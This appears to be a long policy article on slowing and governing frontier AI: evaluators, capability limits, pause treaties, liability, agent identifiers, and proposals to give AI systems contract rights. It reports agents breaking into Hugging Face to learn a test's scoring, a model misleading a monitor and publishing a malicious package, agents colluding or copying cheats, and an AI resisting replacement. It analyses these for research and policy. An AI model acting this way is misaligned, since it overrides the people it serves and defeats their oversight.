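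The blogger Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that it is. METR, an AI evaluator, has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules that govern accountants would force METR to withdraw from such evaluations. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and he notes that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as the example to follow, have legal powers over banks. Amodei's proposed law could make the access permanent, though evaluators might still be too close to the people they evaluate.

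OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but the company can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Working with both companies could help METR notice when one has weaker safeguards than the other. In the two-developer example, evaluators would raise the chance of discovering a violation, but they would impose no penalty beyond bad publicity.

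### What should a limit measure?

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that developers should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that they think even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Under their proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Enforcing such limits would require a way to measure capability.

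A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a yardstick. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, identifies it as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next at position *i*, its perplexity over *n* words is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

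Lower perplexity is better. If a model gives the right word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, its perplexity over the two is 4, as if it had been choosing at random among four words. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They can measure it as soon as pre-training ends, before reinforcement learning begins.

It is hard to use perplexity to limit how capable models become relative to people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found that people are worse at predicting the next word than even small models of that time, which were much less capable than people at most other things. A developer would need other evidence to decide what perplexity corresponds to a dangerous lead over humans.

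Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he gave three reasons not to base a limit on loss alone. Loss does not measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number by changing how they train or test a model, and a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

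oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists the figures behind the first point. These are for OpenAI's models, with a general index of capability on which higher is better:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at 0.88 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast loss falls but not the loss values themselves. Evaluators could reduce this problem by testing every model on the same private text.

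Kaplan's third objection matters most for agents with independent goals. Reinforcement learning can teach a model such goals, as it apparently did at OpenAI, so a limit on loss alone could make such goals more common. Pachocki's proposal allows other measurements alongside loss, so he and Kaplan disagree less on this than they seem to.

Limits on computing power have a similar weakness if they count only pre-training. Caputo (2025) observed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments writing AI laws were assuming that more capable models would come from larger pre-training runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. The research group Epoch AI notes that the same amount of computing yields different gains at different stages of training.

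Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies also report how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power. Such measures reflect people's concerns more directly, but they are harder to turn into a rule. METR found that much of the evidence it saw about research speed at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and a company about to cross a limit would have a strong incentive to prefer the most favourable one.

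### A longer halt

Amodei rejects a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, proposed one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Unlike the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed, the coalition would not exempt a project of its own from the ban.

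The agreement also sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations on training that starts from an existing model, so that developers could not simply shift their effort to reinforcement learning. To enforce the limits, members would keep AI chips in registered facilities that inspectors could monitor. Only clusters with no more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would be exempt. At a typical 40% of its maximum speed, such a cluster would need about five years to carry out 10²⁴ operations. Someone who secretly linked 100 of these clusters could do it in under three weeks, so inspectors would also have to trace chips already sold.

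The agreement also bans research into more efficient training methods, which would undermine these limits. This ban is the most intrusive part of the agreement because researchers can work on such methods with little equipment, so inspectors would have to watch people as well as chips. According to the proposal itself, the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, described a less complete slowdown in 2025. In his "Plan A" situation, governments have enough will for a strong international agreement, which might allow about ten years for work on safety and security. "Plan A" is also the name of the long-range plan published in July 2026 by the team behind *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario about the near future of AI. A decade would allow far more research than Amodei's year or two, but the agreement would have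 to survive several changes of government.

### Who could enforce a slowdown?

American companies that agree to slow down may violate antitrust law. In September 2026, as the Associated Press reported, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. US courts generally require evidence of an actual agreement, and rivals that say or do similar things have not necessarily made one. But a contract to fine any company that trained too fast would look much more like a cartel agreement.

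Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law, while Altman said that safety work could proceed without one. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The legal risk helps explain why Anthropic adopted its waiting period alone, and why Pachocki suggested that companies adopt limits individually. Limits adopted this way are probably safer in court, but a company can drop them without penalty.

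A second lawsuit has the opposite aim. Claims Journal reported that non-profits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings. Unlike the companies' promises, a court order would bind them, but it would not apply to developers in China. A judge would also have to decide, in a single case, a question that Congress has debated for years without resolving.

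Congress may soon try again. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January and that their leaders support a bill on AI. But President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override a veto.

Even a strong American law probably could not provide all the time Amodei wants. He hopes for a year or two, but according to Parekh he also says that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If they fell behind schedule by more than that and China did not, they would lose their lead. Amodei wants tighter export controls on chips to extend that lead. Chinese officials may then suspect that limits on AI are meant to keep their country behind, which would make his third step harder.

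The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. Axios reported that after a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Neither government announced a limit on training or a way to inspect the other's data centres. The incident channel is more modest but more useful against escaped agents, because an early warning could help one country shut down copies that had spread from the other.

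The Toda Peace Institute argues that a coalition of democracies is too narrow for risks on the scale Amodei describes. It proposes a United Nations process on verification, in which the countries most exposed to cyberattacks and biological weapons would help set the standards. This would give a say to people who had no part in building the technology. The process would take time, and the institute wants it to start before the next major leap in capability.

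### Too weak, or too convenient?

Critics of the companies' plans disagree about what is wrong with them. The political scientist Dave Karpf objects to who is making them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning that race and was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his first essay. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit Anthropic. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the second essay.

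Even so, Anthropic is giving up some of its lead by delaying its next model while competitors continue. Amodei also says that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from being sued. A company that mainly wanted comfortable rules would be unlikely to ask for either. Karpf's objection still applies to any limit that a company sets, measures and can withdraw by itself.

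Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the measures are too weak. Amodei hopes that responsible companies will start a "race to the top" by making competitors copy their safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence and that even its standards are "woefully inadequate". If he is right, competitors could copy all of Anthropic's safety practices and still not be safe.

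### Would a slowdown have stopped the attack on Hugging Face?

Most of the proposed limits would have made little difference in July. A waiting period like Anthropic's restricts research that improves future models but allows safety and security work, so a hacking test could go ahead on the first day. A cap on perplexity would have helped only if developers had set it below the level of the models involved. A halt today would stop companies from building more capable agents but leave the existing ones in use, with whatever objectives they learned in training.

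Embedded evaluators would have had the best chance of catching the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught it, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it now works as an embedded evaluator, but the history of the attack supports the argument. An OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages in May, and an outsider reading the same reports might have understood what they meant. The outsider would then have had to persuade OpenAI to stop the tests, because evaluators have no power to end a run.

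OpenAI could also have prevented the attack without slowing down, by isolating and monitoring its agents properly. The argument for slowing down concerns future models. Mythos 5 has already produced arguments that misled one of Anthropic's monitors, and more capable models may mislead even improved monitors. If capabilities grow faster than researchers can learn to detect unintended objectives, such precautions will gradually stop working, and extra time would let the research catch up.

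Extra time would probably help more with other risks than with this one. Hospitals could replace old software before criminals had stronger tools, and governments could prepare for job losses. Neither task depends on solving a scientific problem, but detecting a model's hidden goals does, and nobody knows whether two more years would be enough to solve it.

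## Could law, stronger defences or bargains with AI keep the peace?

Hospitals, courts and legislatures can reduce the danger without waiting for developers to slow down. An attack on a hospital achieves less if the hospital can restore its records within an hour. A company will watch its AI agents more closely if people harmed by the agents can trace them and sue. An AI system that owns money may prefer trading to fighting. These measures address different causes of conflict, and none of them needs a central authority.

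### Hardening the targets

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm. They worry more about people misusing AI than about AI systems escaping control, and they would rather strengthen many possible targets than restrict who may build or obtain powerful AI. Restrictions depend on a single barrier, which could fail if someone steals a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one. Restrictions also leave fewer models in use, so one flaw can affect more people, much as worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s.

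The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), by the same two researchers, supports this with the history of computer security. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. For years, automated tools have also found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download these tools, but they have mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems best. The transition was rough, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

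This history is a good reason to give defenders the best tools. It is weaker evidence that defenders will end up with the advantage again, because the older tools only found flaws, and people had to exploit them. The models that took over the British institute's hardened test network carried out the whole attack themselves.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, favours a similar policy, although he is more worried about superintelligent AI. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, calls it "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means speeding up protective technologies more than those that help attackers. Bitcoinist reports that he wants to defend computers against a hostile AI with sandboxes, secure hardware and formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Such a proof can rule out whole classes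 of flaws, but it can't stop an agent from logging in with an exposed password, as happened at Hugging Face.

Resilience reduces what an agent can gain by force and the advantage of striking first, though it doesn't change the agent's goals. If breaking in takes longer than asking for access, an agent with a task to finish has less reason to break in. Resilience helps less against agents hidden inside the company that built them, because they are already past most of its defences.

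### Institutions that cannot patch

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and will be at real risk. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted security tests there and to reward experts who report flaws. But a hospital with no security staff may only get a longer list of flaws that nobody has time to fix. *The Dual Use Gap*, a post on an online forum, argues that defensive AI helps only those who have access to it, the right people and enough time to respond. If AI made attackers and professional defenders five times as productive, a large bank might keep up, while the hospital would face five times as many attacks with the same defences.

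Some institutions can limit the damage without patching quickly. Engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory in the United States recommend identifying the functions that must not fail and putting the worst failures "out of digital reach". For example, a waterworks could install a pump that physically can't add a dangerous dose of chlorine, whatever command it receives. The pump would still be safe after someone found a new flaw in the software. This approach suits machinery better than information. A hospital can't put its patient records out of digital reach without going back to paper, but it can keep a copy offline and practise working without its network.

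Resilience also requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at these things. It is much easier to issue an order to a few AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. But a delay of a few months helps only institutions that can improve their defences in that time, and some schools and hospitals take years.

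Narayanan and Kapoor's support for open models involves a trade-off. An open-weight model helped Hugging Face's engineers investigate the July attack, but one also powered the experimental worm built by Guan and colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that making AI widely available could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they recommend doing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

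### Knowing whose agent it is

Better defences do not identify the attacker. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed after the agents first misbehaved in July before OpenAI discovered that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed shared technical systems for such problems in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). An agent could carry an identifier, like a car's number plate, that links it to the person or company responsible. Other systems could certify what an agent can do, receive reports of incidents, or undo an agent's actions. If the agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal in June had carried an identifier, someone reading the portal's own logs could have traced it to OpenAI.

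Traceability makes it easier to hold companies liable. Negligence law requires a victim to show that the company was careless, while strict liability makes the company pay for the harm even if it took reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed strict liability and punitive damages for harm from advanced AI.

Suppose monitoring its agents costs a developer $1 million a year and prevents an accident that has a 1% yearly chance of causing $500 million in damage. The expected damage is $5 million a year, so a developer that had to pay for all of it would save money by monitoring. But a start-up worth $20 million can't lose more than $20 million, so its expected loss is $200,000 a year, far less than monitoring costs. Compulsory insurance could correct this, as could punitive damages after smaller accidents that might have been much worse.

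An escaped agent has no reason to carry an identifier and no owner who fears a lawsuit, but other people could restrain it by refusing to deal with it. If banks, cloud providers and software repositories accepted only registered agents and verified people, an unregistered agent would struggle to rent a server or receive a payment. This would hinder agents that have to earn money to keep running much more than worms that run on stolen machines.

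One service with lax checks can undermine the system. Claude Mythos 5 was able to publish its malicious package because it found an email provider that did not ask for a phone number. Agents can also pose as people. To keep them out, websites would have to check everyone's identity more strictly, and many people could no longer use the internet anonymously.

### Rules and penalties for groups of agents

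Agents that are harmless alone may do harm together. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider a future in which general intelligence comes from many specialised agents working together rather than from a single model. They propose that the agents trade in controlled markets where people can audit them and each agent has a reputation to protect.

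*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a "governance graph", which defines who can act, what others can observe, which actions carry a penalty, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. Monitors watch the agents while they work, and rewards and penalties are meant to make obeying the rules the agents' best option.

For example, suppose two agents that set prices for rival shops earn $100 a day each if they compete and $130 each if they both keep prices high. Instructing them not to collude doesn't remove the extra $30 they can earn by colluding. If a monitor catches collusion on one day in four and fines each agent $200, the fines average $50 a day, which is more than the $30 gain, so competing pays better. Pierucci and colleagues present the theory and leave the test to a companion study of pricing agents in a simulated market.

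Vaid's experiments on cheating suggest that this could be hard. Most agents still copied a teammate's cheat after learning that an audit had overturned the decision to accept it. But those agents risked no further penalty, so the experiments do not show how they would have responded to a fine.

A penalty works only if it takes away something the agent needs for its goal. A fine matters to an agent trying to make a profit. The agents that spent days studying the scorer in July might have ignored a fine but responded to a rule that ended their runs. People therefore need some idea of an agent's goal before they can choose a penalty. They also need monitors that the agents cannot fool, and Pierucci and colleagues note that more capable agents can learn to deceive weaker models.

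### Finding the cause

METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to allow in-depth investigations of the worst ones, which independent researchers would lead or review. According to The Decoder, the investigators would ask whether an agent tried to deceive people, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced its behaviour. They would also ask whether the company's planned fix addressed the cause.

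Most of these questions fell outside the investigation at OpenAI. The answers would help a developer decide whether clearer instructions are enough or the training has to change. METR suggests experiments that remove part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. It also wants investigators to be able to interview staff.

A full investigation could take weeks or months, and by then the developer may have trained another model in the same way. METR says narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner. Neither kind can begin unless someone outside the company learns of the incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that even under European law, incidents like the Hugging Face attack could go unreported unless regulators interpret the rules according to their purpose. Embedded evaluators may notice more, but for now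 they work at the companies' invitation.

### Giving an AI system something to lose

Penalties may not deter an AI system that expects its owner to delete it anyway. Salib and Goldstein therefore argue that the law should first give such systems something to lose. They are writing about misaligned systems that are roughly as powerful as people, like those in Goldstein's work on war.

Under current law, an AI system with independent goals is its developer's property. The developer has good reason to replace it, because a system that shares 40% of the developer's goals is worth less than one that shares 80%. If the system resisted, as it has good reason to do, the police and the courts would side with the developer. In the model, each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower it permanently.

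Contract rights add the option of trading. The numbers are illustrative, and only their relative size matters:

| AI system | People | Payoffs under current law (AI, people) | Payoffs with contract rights (AI, people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 1,000 |
| Attacks | Do not attack | 5,000 and 0 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Does not attack | Attack | 0 and 5,000 | 0 and 5,000 |
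| Does not attack | Do not attack | 3,000 and 3,000 | More than 5,000 each, from repeated trade |

Under current law, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it is peaceful. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given each of them 3,000.

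A promise not to delete AI systems would not reliably solve this. Salib and Goldstein consider a law under which people still make an AI system work for them but treat it less harshly. The system gets 1,500 and people get 3,500, so the system does better to obey than to fight. But if a successful attack yielded only 3,999 in total, no such arrangement would work, because the AI system would need more than 1,000 to obey and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to leaving the system alone. Such a promise is also hard to believe, because everything it gives to the AI system comes at people's expense.

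The two sides also could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose small, ordinary contracts instead. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If either side failed to deliver, the other could sue.

In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking. The AI system would also need property rights, to keep what it earned, and the right to sue anyone who damaged it. Salib and Goldstein would not give it a right to copy or improve itself or to keep its workings private, because these could make it much stronger or harder to assess. They take no firm position on political rights such as voting.

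### How much trade would be enough?

The result depends on how much each side values the future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades required. That holds only if both sides are patient enough. If each side values the next trade at δ times the current one, an endless series of trades is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994.

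With one trade a day, peace would require each side to value a trade a year from now at more than about 80% of the same trade today, after allowing for the risk that the arrangement breaks down. If an AI system saw a 25% chance each year that a new government would cancel its rights, it would do better to attack. If each trade were worth 30 instead of 3, about 11% would be enough. Peace therefore depends on how valuable trade is compared with plunder, and nobody knows this for AI systems.

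Contract rights also do not make peace the only stable outcome. As the table shows, a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. If the trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same, but a 10% chance is enough if the trade is worth 14,000. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, while people could still make AI systems work for nothing. Because people would be giving something up, this would be better evidence of their intentions than a promise.

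Research on people gives some support to the idea that trade promotes peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. But European countries traded heavily with one another before the First World War, and no human trading partner can copy itself or double its abilities within months, as an AI might.

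### Would people have anything to sell?

Trade can continue even if AI systems become better than people at every job. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty takes an hour to do them and charges $300. Alice still hires her, because doing the work herself would cost $500 in lost earnings. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers so that it could use every chip for its own goals.

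Bargains with an AI system work only if people do not use up whatever it is short of. People can live without advanced chips, but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein admit that an AI system short of energy might do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

Even when both sides gain from trade, people may not earn enough to live on. If an AI system could do a day's server maintenance for $5, it would not pay a person $6 to do it. Salib and Goldstein think people could become very rich by working for AI systems but say this is not guaranteed.

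### Would rights make AI systems too strong?

An AI system with a bank account could buy more computing power, political influence or weapons. It could also gain control of resources without breaking any law. If AI systems started with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 20% a year while people's grew by 5%, they would own half of it within about 35 years. A government could tax them, but very high taxes would remove their reason to trade.

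Salib and Goldstein reply that the AI systems they have in mind would almost certainly come into conflict with people if they had no rights. Rights would at worst delay the conflict, though the AI systems might be much stronger by then. To prevent that, the law could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence, and could require them to record how they use computing power. A system that owned property could lose it for breaking these rules. The penalty would depend on how much the violation helped the system escape control, even if the violation had not yet caused harm.

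The reply depends on how likely conflict would be without rights. Suppose conflict is certain and people would lose half the time. Rights that cut the chance of conflict to 40% would then help even if people lost 90% of the remaining conflicts, because their chance of defeat would fall from 50% to 36%. But if the chance of conflict without rights were only 30%, people's chance of defeat would be 15%. Rights that reduced the chance of conflict to 20% but strengthened AI systems enough to win 90% of conflicts would raise it to 18%. The near-certainty of conflict comes from the payoffs Salib and Goldstein chose, not from evidence about how AI systems behave.

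Courts might also be unable to bind an AI system much stronger than the people who run the courts. Salib and Goldstein answer that the law would still influence how judges, police and companies treated AI systems, and would show AI systems that people intended to trade. They concede that rights would make no difference to an AI system that needed nothing from people and could defeat them while losing almost nothing. They think such a system would have to be extremely powerful, because people could destroy things it valued even as they lost. People could prepare to do this by building a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. But the mechanism would deter an AI system only if that system still needed new chips and could not disable the mechanism first.

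### Who would answer for the damage?

Some critics object to giving AI systems any rights. According to Catholic World News, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October 2026 that rights or legal personhood for AI systems risk obscuring human responsibility. A company could, for instance, give each of its agents a separate legal identity and $10,000. If an agent then caused $1 million in damage, the company could tell the victims to sue the agent.

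Salib and Goldstein point out that corporations are not human but already own property, make contracts and appear in court. They also argue that laws aimed only at people will fail once AI systems can operate without human oversight. But people still run corporations, and courts can punish them personally for many crimes. A legislature could answer much of the Pope's objection by making developers liable for whatever their AI systems could not pay. But this would give developers a reason to keep control of AI systems that are supposed to be free to pursue their own goals.

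Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, has called protecting the welfare of AI models "very dangerous". TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he thinks models will become very hard to control if they learn in training that their welfare matters. Salib and Goldstein do not base their proposal on welfare, and they say it would work the same way whether or not AI systems can suffer. But Suleyman's concern also applies to property, because a model that learns it can own things and sue people may come to treat its own interests as something to defend.

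Salib and Goldstein say it might be wise, if feasible, to ban misaligned AI systems of this kind until developers can make them safe. Their proposal is for a world in which such systems appear anyway. Suleyman's advice makes most sense while developers can still avoid creating them.

Existing agents would have little use for these rights, because none is known to have a long-term goal that savings could help it reach. Salib and Goldstein would grant AI systems rights as soon as the systems can use them for their own benefit, and they compare today's models to children, who can usually cancel their contracts. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so to find out how a test was scored, and OpenAI could have given them that information without any change in the law.
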